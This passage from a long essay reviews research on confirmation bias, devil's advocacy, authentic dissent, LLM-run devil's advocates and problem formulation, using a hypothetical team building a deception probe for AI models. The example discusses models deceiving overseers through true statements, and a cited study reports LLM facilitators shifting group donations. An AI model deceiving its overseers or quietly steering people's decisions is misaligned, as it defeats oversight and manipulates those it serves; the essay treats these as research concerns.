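The experiment is weak evidence. Sanna and Schwarz divided their 227 students by timing, type of list and exam result, which left 20 groups of about 11 people each. There are also concerns about Sanna's other work. He resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after another psychologist had reported "odd statistical patterns" in his data, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* counts eight retracted papers, one of them on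 feelings of ease. The journal that published the 3-versus-12 experiment later withdrew a different paper of his, and its notice, *Retraction of "Construing Collective Concerns"*, quotes him as calling the data "invalid" and taking sole responsibility. The 2004 paper is not among the retractions that Retraction Watch names.

*Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post on the psychologist Uli Schimmack's blog Replication Index, examined other ease-of-retrieval studies by Sanna that journals had not retracted. All nine effects were larger than one standard deviation, which is far from typical of such research. Schwarz replied under the post that he saw no reason why the hindsight experiments he had published with Sanna would not replicate, since they agreed with many other studies, though he had not been present when Sanna ran the experiments.

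The wider literature therefore matters more than this one experiment, though psychologists disagree about what it shows. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies that had people list few or many examples. They left out the 2004 experiment because it did not report enough statistics. In conditions meant to reproduce the original effect, where people judged the thing they had recalled, the average correlation was 0.25. It fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In the studies that measured how easy recall felt, that feeling explained only about half of the effect.

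Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that this correction did not go far enough. Seven data points from samples of fewer than ten people strongly influenced the estimate, and six of them came from one dissertation on children. When Schimmack weighted the same data by sample size, the corrected effect was practically zero (0.006). In his own updated analysis of 128 studies, 83 per cent reported a significant result, but he estimated that only 8 per cent of all the tests researchers had run would have produced one.

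Large replications support the sceptics. Yeager and colleagues repeated the assertiveness experiment with 1,323 people and did not find the effect. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, 2021) reports the same result with 661 people. Its three further studies, each with more than 300 people, also found no effect of ease of recall on eyewitnesses' confidence.

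Schwarz reasonably objects that the theory is about the experience of difficulty, not the length of the list, so a failed replication in which the longer list didn't feel harder is weak evidence against it. But in three of the four studies by Groncki and colleagues, people did find the longer task harder, and their judgements still did not change. The effect may still occur when people have little settled knowledge to draw on. Schimmack singles out a set of studies on judging how expensive a shop is as worth replicating. A researcher who has worked on a project for six months probably has more settled knowledge to draw on.

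Short lists may not reliably lower confidence either. In an experiment on romantic attraction from *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)*, people who tried to recall three failures expected about as much future success (4.23) as people who tried to recall three successes (4.21).

The claim that listing twelve objections makes people complacent is therefore too weakly supported to base a procedure on. A more practical reason to keep the list short is that someone has to check each objection. A team can test three specific objections in a week but will probably skim a list of twelve and file it. If the first three are all about sample size, the team should replace them rather than add nine more.

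### Training people to look for contrary evidence

A prompt works only when someone remembers to use it, so some psychologists have tried to train the habit. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested such training on analysts who estimate the risk of floods, pandemics and war. They recruited 71 analysts at a conference in a European country, more than half of those who contribute to its national risk assessment, and 118 master's students on risk-related courses. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed tests both before and after the training.

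The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on cognitive biases and, after a break, worked together on a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The tests measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis and neglect evidence that refutes it. On some items, participants chose which cards would test a rule, and on others they chose how to find the cause of an outcome. Half the participants took one version of the test first and half took the other, so a difference in difficulty between the versions could not produce the result.

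Analysts showed less confirmation bias than students, on both general questions and questions about risk. Both groups improved by similar amounts after the training, but even the trained analysts gave the biased answer on more than a third of the items. Both groups also considered themselves less biased than the average person, and these self-ratings did not correlate with their test scores. Researchers may likewise fail to notice their own bias, so they would do better to schedule time for considering the opposite than to wait until they feel biased.

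The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Participants took the second test on the same day, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts. The researchers did not check whether the analysts later produced better risk assessments. As in most such experiments, the test items supplied the hypothesis, so participants had no chance to notice if it was the wrong one to test.

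Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, *Debiasing training improves decision making in the field*, as evidence that training carries over to real decisions. Scopelliti and Morewedge also co-authored the risk-analyst study, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

An experiment on police investigation, published in January 2026 as *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, is less encouraging. Its 293 participants rated the guilt of a suspect who was innocent. The researchers encouraged some to concentrate on the evidence instead of the suspect, some to try to falsify their own beliefs, and some to do both. None of these strategies made the ratings more accurate, even though most participants passed checks on whether they had understood the instructions. The researchers suggest that the intervention was too brief to disrupt an entrenched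 bias and that demanding instructions may make people fall back on intuition. It may also matter that people told to prove themselves wrong can look for flaws in the case against a suspect without imagining how someone else committed the crime.

Longer training may work better. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a study in which social science students reasoned better about statistics in their last year of college than in their first, and improved more than students of the humanities or natural sciences. Several years of coursework would be hard for a research team to fit in, however.

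### Prompts aimed at the problem

A prompt meant to expose drift should supply a plausible rival to the question, which "how could this result be wrong?" does not do. These wordings attempt it:

- Suppose our result is correct and the intended problem is still unsolved. How could both be true?
- What other question does this result answer at least as well?
- If the result had come out the other way, would we have accepted it as an answer to the intended problem?

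As with the reworded premortems, somebody has to read out the original problem first. None of the three prompts has been tested as a check on drift. The last has the strongest basis in research because it applies the method of Lord and colleagues to the link between a result and the problem, but their experiments did not involve research plans. It should also produce fewer false alarms than an open request for objections, since a team whose data do bear on the problem can answer yes.

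To answer the last prompt, the probe team would have to imagine that its probe had scored 0.5, no better than chance, on the instructed falsehoods. The team would probably have objected that a model following an instruction to say something false isn't really deceiving anyone, and this objection is equally valid when the score is 0.97.

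## Devil's advocates compared with people who really disagree

Someone who considers the opposite has to come up with the rival view without help. A team whose members all see a project the same way may fail to think of one, so organisations often appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. In experiments, this generally works better than no opposition but worse than *authentic dissent*, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view.

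### The two procedures

The Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587, according to the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). The devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that their miracles were fraudulent. He was only one safeguard in a process that could take decades.

Management researchers turned the devil's advocate role into a procedure for groups. Typically, the group splits in two. One half writes a recommendation with the assumptions and facts behind it, and the other half criticises all of it without proposing an alternative. The first half then revises its recommendation, and the exchange continues until both halves can accept the result.

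In *dialectical inquiry*, the critics have more to do. They write down assumptions contrary to those behind the plan and build a counter-plan on them. The two halves then debate which assumptions to keep and draw up a final plan from those. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, traces the method to a 1969 study by Mason and counts 52 studies of the two techniques since then. Mason wanted to expose managers' hidden assumptions and give them a broader view of the planning problem, and a check on research drift has a similar purpose.

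Suppose the deception team tried both methods. A devil's advocate might say that the probe's test set is too small or that its score will fall on larger models. In dialectical inquiry, the critics might identify the assumption that a model told to say something false resembles a model deceiving its overseers. They would then assume the opposite and plan a project on that basis, perhaps a search for models that mislead people without being told to. That plan would bring the team back towards its intended problem. But the critics can only reverse an assumption they have noticed, and a team that has drifted may never have written this one down.

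### Better than no opposition

In many early experiments, participants worked alone. Schweiger and Finger (1984) note that much of the research used a task in which people learn to predict a number from several cues, such as a company's results from economic indicators. Participants typically read an expert's advice on how to use the cues. Some read only that, some also read a critique of it (devil's advocacy), and some also read a second expert's contrary advice (dialectical inquiry).

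Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on these techniques in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise say that both techniques had outperformed "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches".

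An unchallenged expert is a weak baseline. Schweiger and Finger also found signs that the order of the reading material affected the results, and they doubted that the experiments had implemented either method properly. Still, written critiques improved predictions, which is some evidence that criticism can help even when nobody sincerely believes it.

Later experiments had groups do the arguing. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers working on strategic planning. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and others worked towards a consensus. Groups that used either method of arguing made better decisions than the consensus groups, and their members reported re-evaluating their own assumptions more. That second result is the most relevant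 to drift, although it was self-reported and the experimenters had set the problem.

The arguing left members of these groups less accepting of their group's decision than members of consensus groups were. In an earlier experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), members of such groups were also less satisfied and less keen to go on working together. A research team has to work together for months after the meeting, and somebody has to carry out its decision. Lower acceptance could simply mean that people had understood the plan's weaknesses, but it could also make them slow to act on it.

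It is unclear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Schweiger and colleagues found no difference. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex, poorly structured planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Fjermestad finds that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad also finds that results depend on whether people take part in the argument or only read it.

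The field studies resemble a research project more closely than the experiments do, because they involved practising managers with a leader, whereas most of the experiments used students and had no leader. But a case study rarely shows how the same managers would have done without the technique. Dialectical inquiry may in principle work better against research drift, because it attacks assumptions, but these studies do not establish that it does.

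### The same words from a sincere opponent

Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years. In 1998, she and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test them. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges, the lowest being "$1 to $75,000" and the highest "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier testing that people favoured a low award in this case, and every participant chose a figure below $150,000.

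Each participant read scripted messages from the others. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. B's sincere and role-played arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded whether each thought was the participant's own or a paraphrase, and which side it favoured.

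People who faced a sincere opponent had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in defence of their original position. Nemeth concludes that the technique appears to do the reverse of what its users intend. But the comparison she describes is between a devil's advocate and a sincere opponent, so it does not show that a devil's advocate makes people more one-sided than no opposition would.

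Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether the devil's advocate failed because participants could not tell what B really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice who typed from a script. In one condition she appeared to dissent sincerely. In the others the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real view, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could.

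Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after facing a sincere dissenter than after facing a devil's advocate. What the group knew about the devil's advocate's beliefs made no difference. The benefit disappeared when the experimenter had asked her to make her arguments, even if everyone knew that she believed them.

Nemeth suggests that people respond to the courage of someone who dissents without being asked. They also know that they can't persuade someone playing a role to change position, so they may treat the discussion as an exercise.

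Another explanation is that a devil's advocate objects to every proposal, so the fact that she objects is not evidence that a particular proposal is flawed. Sincere critics object only to some proposals, so it is reasonable to pay more attention when they object, even before hearing their argument.

But this can't be the whole explanation. In the version where everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed her arguments, people had the same information about her opinion as in the sincere version but still came up with fewer solutions. Her assigned role seems to have changed how they listened.

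Both experiments come from the same research group, and neither measured whether people reached a correct decision. A team could list many creative solutions to the wrong problem. The results matter for drift mainly because they bear on whether a team believes an objection. If a colleague says "as devil's advocate, I'd argue that this isn't deception at all", the probe team may respond with several good reasons why instructed falsehoods are a sensible place to start, which would leave the leader with a more polished defence of the substitute problem than before the meeting.

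### Groups that disagreed before they met

Scripts allow a clean comparison but leave out the give and take of a real discussion. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, instead put 201 employees and managers from various organisations into groups of three. In some groups, all three members already favoured the same option. In others, two favoured one option and the third favoured another. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and the rest did not.

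The researchers measured confirmation bias in how the groups searched for further information. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Differences in confidence explained an important part of the result, which fits the idea that people look for contrary evidence when they are less sure of themselves.

This outcome is useful for studying drift, because a team that looks only for papers in which instructed lies generalise well is unlikely to discover that it has changed the question. But the groups were looking for information about options they already had, and a team could search fairly for evidence about two probes without looking for evidence about whether to build one at all.

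Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues later studied decision quality in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006). They had 135 three-person groups choose among four candidates for a job. The task was a *hidden profile*, meaning that no member's own information was enough to identify the best candidate, so the members had to pool what they knew. Disagreement before the discussion again improved decisions.

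Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even invest more in it, which sounds much like what happens in a drifted project. Participants first chose individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three who agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

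This result may not contradict the finding of Nemeth and colleagues that an assigned role undermines sincere dissent, because the two experiments measured different things and the members who disagreed in Greitemeyer's groups could also speak for themselves. Perhaps a formal round of criticism gives real dissenters an opening to speak, which doesn't help a group whose members all agree. A team could try to get the benefits of both the role and sincere dissent by assigning the role to someone other than its sincere critic, though nobody seems to have tested this.

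Drift may also be harder to stop than escalation, because a group that keeps putting money into a losing alternative can see the losses, whereas the probe team sees its score go up every week.

### Different baselines

The findings on devil's advocacy look contradictory mainly because researchers compared it with different things and measured different outcomes:

| Research | Comparison | Outcome | Result for devil's advocacy |
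|---|---|---|---|
| Schwenk's meta-analysis, as summarised by De Dreu and Weingart | No devil's advocate | Individual judgements | Better |
| Schweiger and colleagues | Consensus groups | Decision quality and acceptance | Better decisions, lower acceptance |
| Nemeth's compensation experiment, in Spirituality & Health | Sincere dissenter with the same script | Thoughts about the case | More thoughts defending one's first view |
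| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissenter with the same script | Solutions to a management problem | Fewer and less creative |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Groups with real disagreement | Bias in the search for information | Less effective at preventing bias |

A devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still help less than someone who really disagrees. The two bodies of research also concern different effects. A critique of an expert's advice gives people points they would otherwise have missed, which can improve their judgement no matter who wrote the critique. In Nemeth's experiments, everyone who met opposition received the same points, so any difference had to come from how people treated the person presenting them.

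A competent devil's advocate might supply an objection that nobody on a research team has thought of. But if the team has already heard an objection and dismissed it, hearing it again from someone with an assigned role will probably not change their minds.

### Language models in the role

A language model could take over some of the awkward parts of playing devil's advocate. People often argue badly for positions they do not hold, and colleagues may come to dislike someone who constantly opposes them, according to research reviewed in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026). A model can keep producing objections without putting anyone's career at risk.

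Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested four versions of a devil's advocate run on GPT-3.5, with 350 people in 120 groups. Each group predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate AI model that the researchers had trained on a biased sample. The devil's advocate opposed either that advice or the group's majority view, and either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout. Only the version that opposed the AI advice throughout significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because it is one barely significant result among four. Opposing the majority, the traditional job of a devil's advocate, had no significant effect on how well groups used the advice.

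People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found something like the opposite. Its 48 participants formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus the seniors were supposed to decide. The background information led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. Each group made one decision without AI and another with GPT-4o posting a counterargument after about every eight messages.

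With the AI, average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Participants' sense that they could safely speak up did not change significantly. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 96 people in 24 groups. Juniors were again more satisfied when the AI offered counterarguments, but about 80 per cent of final decisions across the experiment still matched the seniors' preference. The two papers report an identical mean and standard deviation for juniors' feelings of safety in this condition (4.08 and 2.15), so the larger experiment probably includes the earlier groups and should not count as an independent replication.

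Participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the criticism worked. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, divide real donations among charities. Their models were general facilitators rather than devil's advocates. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator and mostly credited it with making them more inclusive, but neither consensus nor measures of equal participation improved. The facilitators also shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. A research team that lets a model criticise its plans could similarly be pleased with the discussion while the model nudges it towards a different project.

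*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for accuracy. In a hidden-profile task, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Everyone saw four ratings of each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the ratings. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast.

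Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) agreed unanimously on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) did so, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The researchers tested the three interventions only as a package, so the results don't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. Although a devil's advocate is meant to interrupt agreement, unanimous votes, correct or not, were also much more common in groups with the model. Part of the gain may reflect this, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate.

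These groups also started with real differences, since each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In that respect they resemble the mixed groups in which Greitemeyer and colleagues found less escalation. A model would have fewer differences to draw on in a drifted team whose members all have the same information. The participants also knew the rule for identifying the best candidate, so they had no reason to question the problem.

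Han and Martelaro came closer to doing so. They point out that in design, conflict can change the problem itself as well as improve judgements about it. They asked 45 design students, each working alone, to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students simply reviewed their own work. Others followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected. The rest received two rounds of four objections from an AI agent. Each objection challenged the student's proposal and was tied to a particular stakeholder.

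Both the prompts and the agent led students to report more reconsideration and make more improvements than unaided review did. The agent raised more conflicting perspectives than the prompts did, and students who used it generated and discarded more ideas. Discarding ideas is promising, because a team that has drifted may have to give something up. But the experiment was small, with 45 students in three conditions, and the researchers did not test whether anyone noticed when one problem had been substituted for another.

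The format would be easy to adopt. The probe team could ask for objections from a person who will use the probe to monitor a deployed model. That person might well ask what happens when the model misleads them with true statements. The written prompts would be sensible to try first because they need no AI.

None of these experiments compared a language model with a sincere human dissenter, so they have the same gap as the older research. Several used models that are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may think of better objections. But better arguments may not be enough. In the experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, people responded differently to someone playing a role than to someone who really disagreed, although the arguments were identical. One senior in the 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues said of the model, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

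### Attempts to repair the method

Nemeth suggests that groups without a dissenter have someone write a long case against their decision. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes how the investment firm Finchwood Capital does this. After the firm decides to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about them. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without an actual dissenter.

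The idea is plausible because the exercise affects the writer as well as the audience. The experiments on hypothetical events showed that people who explain how something could be true tend to find it more likely, so several days of explaining might turn an assigned critic into a partly sincere one. But the evidence is a single anecdote, and when Schlitz asked how the practice had affected the firm's performance, Nemeth described only the practice. The subject of the memo also matters, because a researcher told to argue that "this probe is worse than it looks" could write ten thoughtful pages without mentioning the intended problem.

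Rotating the role of devil's advocate would keep any one person from becoming known as the member who always objects. It would also give everyone practice. Schweiger and colleagues found that experience with the methods improved decisions and saved time, although consensus groups improved with experience too. Rotation would not make the criticism more sincere, and judging by Nemeth's results, people would discount each new devil's advocate as they had the last.

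Anonymous objections are meant to let people who really disagree speak without risk, but in a small group, colleagues can often guess who wrote an unusual comment. Lee and colleagues tried to solve this in the second half of their 2026 experiment. Juniors could send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own, mixed in with counterarguments it had generated. Only the juniors knew about this feature.

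Having an AI present juniors' ideas anonymously backfired. On a seven-point scale, their feeling of safety averaged 3.17, compared with 4.25 in discussions without AI, and they felt more marginalised. Several said that the group had ignored their ideas when the AI presented them, and one felt intimidated as a result. The comparison rests on only 12 juniors, and it may not apply to ordinary anonymous comments, which come from a person. Still, it illustrates a trade-off. Hiding the author protects the dissenter, but it also hides that somebody believes the objection, which seems to be why authentic dissent is effective.

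The remaining option is to recruit someone who already disagrees. The Catholic Church, which had abolished the traditional devil's advocate in 1983, did this when it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood. It invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still led the Church to examine the evidence more carefully, because she thinks dissent makes people think harder even when the dissenter is wrong.

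This option has the strongest experimental support, but real dissenters have a hard time in organisations. *Minority influence in organizations* (De Dreu and Beersma, 2001) reviews research in which groups press dissenters to change their minds or exclude them from further discussion. In one survey of consultants, engineers and managers, people were more willing to dissent if their group had reacted well to dissent before, and less willing if the group's objectives were clearer. The survey could not establish causes, but the second result is a little worrying for a team like the probe group, whose weekly score gives everyone a clear objective.

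De Dreu and Beersma also distinguish dissenters who defend the status quo from those who want to change it, including those who want the group to return to an earlier position. Defenders have an advantage because change takes effort and resources, and its results are uncertain. De Dreu and Beersma expect dissenters who want change to have less influence and to seem more annoying, because they are outnumbered and also have to argue against the status quo. Someone who tells a drifted team to return to its original question has both disadvantages.

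A team recruiting a sincere dissenter should therefore check what the person disagrees with. A researcher who thinks the probe should read a different layer of the network is a sincere dissenter and might improve the probe considerably, but accepts the problem as the team has defined it. The team needs someone who already doubted, before anyone asked, that falsehoods a model is instructed to tell are deception.

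## Exercises that question the problem statement itself

If a team knows no one who already doubts that it is working on the right problem, it can hold an exercise to debate the problem statement itself. Management researchers have designed several such exercises, partly because they suspect that the better-known forms of structured argument start too late, after somebody has decided what the problem is.

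### The objection to debating plans

Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2008), in *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation*, object that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both take the problem as given. People who use these methods mainly examine whether a set of solutions and their underlying assumptions are valid. They spend little time on *problem formulation*, turning a symptom such as falling profits into questions precise enough to begin searching for solutions.

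The objection fits the experiments on these methods, in which the experimenters supplied the problem, but it is less fair to the people who developed dialectical methods. One of them, Ian Mitroff, also helped define the error of the third kind and wanted structured debate to prevent it. In *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, he and Ralph Kilmann advise consultants to collect several definitions of a problem, debate them to bring out their assumptions, and combine their strengths in a new definition. Participants should include those who experience the problem and those a solution would affect.

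Kilmann and Mitroff illustrate this with a hotel whose guests complain about waiting for the lifts. An engineer proposes faster lifts or more of them. A psychologist suggests that the guests are bored, so the manager puts mirrors beside the lifts and most of the complaints stop. This is a teaching story rather than evidence. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, sets it in an office building, gives the idea to a young assistant in human resources, and credits a "fable" by Russell Ackoff. If the guests had been missing trains, the mirrors would have solved an easier problem than the one they were complaining about. So a debate over definitions can lead people away from the intended problem as well as back to it, although they would at least know they had changed it.

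Dialectical debates often do begin with plans. *Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST)* (Gass and Harris, 2001) describes a procedure in which each subgroup advocates a different strategy and identifies the assumption on which it depends. The objection from Baer and colleagues therefore applies to a common way of using these methods, but a team can avoid it by having its subgroups defend different problem statements. The article they eventually published, *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2012), omits the objection.

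### Writing down what has to be true

Mitroff developed strategic assumption surfacing with Richard Mason and James Emshoff. The steps below combine two accounts of the method, the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* and Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis* (2011). Kilmann applies it to problem definitions as well as plans.

1. The organisers form groups of six to eight people. Members of a group should get on well, but the groups should differ from one another in knowledge and viewpoint.
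2. Each group states a conclusion, such as a definition of the problem, and lists everyone with a stake in it.
3. For each stakeholder, the group writes down what would have to be true for the conclusion to be right, however ridiculous it sounds.
4. The group drops any assumption whose opposite would make no real difference. It rates the others by importance and certainty and debates which matter most.
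5. The groups meet and present their ratings, taking only clarifying questions at first. They then debate the assumptions on which they disagree.
6. Everyone tries to agree on a common set of assumptions. Any that they cannot settle become questions for further research, and they hold a final debate when the answers come in.

The third step is the most useful for a team that has drifted, because in it people who fully support a plan work out what the plan requires. This step doesn't require anyone to notice or doubt an assumption beforehand, as dialectical inquiry does.

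The two accounts define "certain" differently. In the Institute for Manufacturing's version, a certain assumption is one that people are sure is true. Kilmann also counts assumptions that people are sure are false, and says that groups are most surprised when they write down an important assumption and see at once that it is false. Kilmann calls the important but uncertain assumptions the *critical region* and advises groups to collect information about them.

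Kilmann ran a nine-hour workshop for 20 specialists in organisational change. One group argued that companies could best improve through human resources, another through organisational development (culture and working relationships) and a third through organisational design (formal structure). Their lists of stakeholders overlapped by about 95 per cent, but their assumptions were very different. Six representatives then compared the assumptions and realised that each group had assumed the other two had already done their work. The human resources specialists, for instance, assumed that a company's culture and structure were already sound.

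Kilmann admits to having no scientific results from the workshop, but it suggests that a debate that starts from rival solutions, as this one did, can still reveal people's assumptions about the problem. The outcome is less encouraging. The representatives decided that companies always need all three approaches, so no specialist had to give anything up. A research team that has drifted could reach the same kind of agreement by keeping its current project and adding a second one on the original question.

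### Rating the probe team's assumptions

Suppose the probe team begins with the conclusion "Our probe will help overseers catch a model that is deceiving them." Four of its assumptions might look like this:

| Stakeholder | What would have to be true | Importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | They accept the score as a fair way to compare probes. | Low | Fairly certain (true) |
| The developer | It can read the model's activations while the model is in use. | High | Fairly certain (true) |
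| The overseers | They can investigate an alarm before the model does any damage. | High | Uncertain |
| The monitored model | When it deceives its overseers, its activations resemble those of a model told to say something false. | High | Uncertain |

Kilmann's stakeholders are people, groups and organisations, but the team should list the monitored model too, because the plan depends on how it behaves.

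The team can see the substitution in the assumption about the monitored model, because the intended problem and the substitute problem appear there in the same sentence. Reading them together shows the team that the problems are different and that it has been relying on a resemblance between them. "Uncertain" is the right rating because Luikham's results support the resemblance and Cooney and colleagues' results count against it.

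The assumption about overseers is just as important and uncertain, but that would be true even of a perfect deception probe, so an assumption's place in the critical region does not by itself indicate drift. The team should look for assumptions that equate what it measures with what it wanted to measure.

The results depend heavily on the conclusion the team writes at the start. A team that has drifted might well write, "Our probe separates true statements from false ones better than earlier probes do." The obvious stakeholders are then reviewers and rival groups, and the assumptions concern test data and fair comparisons. Listing stakeholders still offers some protection, because someone may ask who will use the probe and what they need from it. This is a reason to prefer the method to an open request for objections, though nobody seems to have compared the two on research plans.

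The search for agreement is a weakness. The Institute for Manufacturing lets groups modify a contentious assumption until everyone accepts it. The probe team could satisfy everyone by changing "resemble" to "resemble in some respects", but that would commit them to almost nothing. Kilmann adds that a group can sometimes influence its stakeholders so that an assumption becomes true. A company may reasonably try to change what its customers want, but the probe team has already done something similar with worse results, by telling its models to make false statements because it needed models that made them.

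### Symptoms first, then causes

Baer and colleagues designed a process, *collaborative structured inquiry*, to keep people from discussing solutions too early. It begins with the symptom that prompted the inquiry and has two phases.

In the framing phase, a facilitator forbids any talk of causes or solutions. Members silently write down related symptoms, with evidence for each, then take turns reading theirs out. The group discusses every symptom until everyone agrees whether to include it, then writes a document whose wording everyone accepts.

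In the formulation phase, the group does the same for causes, and solutions are still off limits. Each cause that could explain at least one symptom counts as a possible formulation of the problem. The group sends both documents to outside stakeholders and asks them to add missing symptoms or causes and give their evidence.

Participants may not propose solutions because every solution implies a particular problem. Baer and colleagues describe a business school whose graduates, according to recruiters, lacked communication and analytic skills. Committee members from accounting and finance quickly proposed more courses in those subjects, and their colleagues responded with solutions of their own. It is less obvious who would gain or lose from a list of symptoms. Silent writing is meant to counter groups' tendency to discuss mostly what everyone already knows. In a 1989 experiment that Baer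 and colleagues cite, students choosing a candidate for student president mentioned 46 per cent of the information they all had but only 18 per cent of the information that just one member had.

The probe team had a solution in mind from its first meeting, which was to read deception from a model's activations. Under these rules, it would have to begin with a symptom, perhaps that overseers who read a model's answers cannot tell when the model is misleading them. Possible causes are that the model says things it knows to be false, that it tells the truth selectively, and that the overseers see too little of what it does. The team could then see that a probe for false statements addresses only the first cause.

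In the sixth month, however, the team may be focused on the drop in the probe's score on long transcripts. The process would then produce a thorough analysis of the substitute problem. One of its rules could make this worse, because Baer and colleagues treat a formulation as irrelevant if it would also produce unlisted symptoms. "We trained the probe on the wrong kind of behaviour" might explain the drop, but it also implies that the probe will miss deception by true statements. If nobody has listed that symptom, the rule excludes the most important explanation.

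Requiring unanimity could also backfire. Baer and colleagues prefer it to majority voting because a majority can settle on a compromise before people have shared what they know. But it gives every member a veto, and a leader attached to the current dataset could use that veto to keep an unwelcome formulation out of the document.

### Evidence from companies

The best-known figure in this field comes from *Formulating strategic problems* (Lyles, 1981), which compared 33 case histories with Marjorie Lyles's model of how organisations define a strategic problem. Baer and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the problems that went through problem solving there had to go back to formulation, which they take as a sign that many managers had defined the problem badly or skipped the step. Lyles's later summary, in *Strategic Problem Formulation* (Lyles and Thomas, 1988), was that most organisations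 return to formulation at least once and that many first define the wrong problem or avoid it. Lyles and Mitroff (1984) note in *The Impact of Socio-Political Influences On Strategic Problem Formulation* that settling on a definition can take several years.

The cases show that companies often change their first definition of a problem, which is a good reason to schedule a second look. However, the 75 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often companies work on the wrong problem. Some may have gone back for other reasons, since Lyles and Thomas say that re-examining a problem also helps managers to build support. Others may have had the wrong problem and never noticed, and these cases most resemble research drift.

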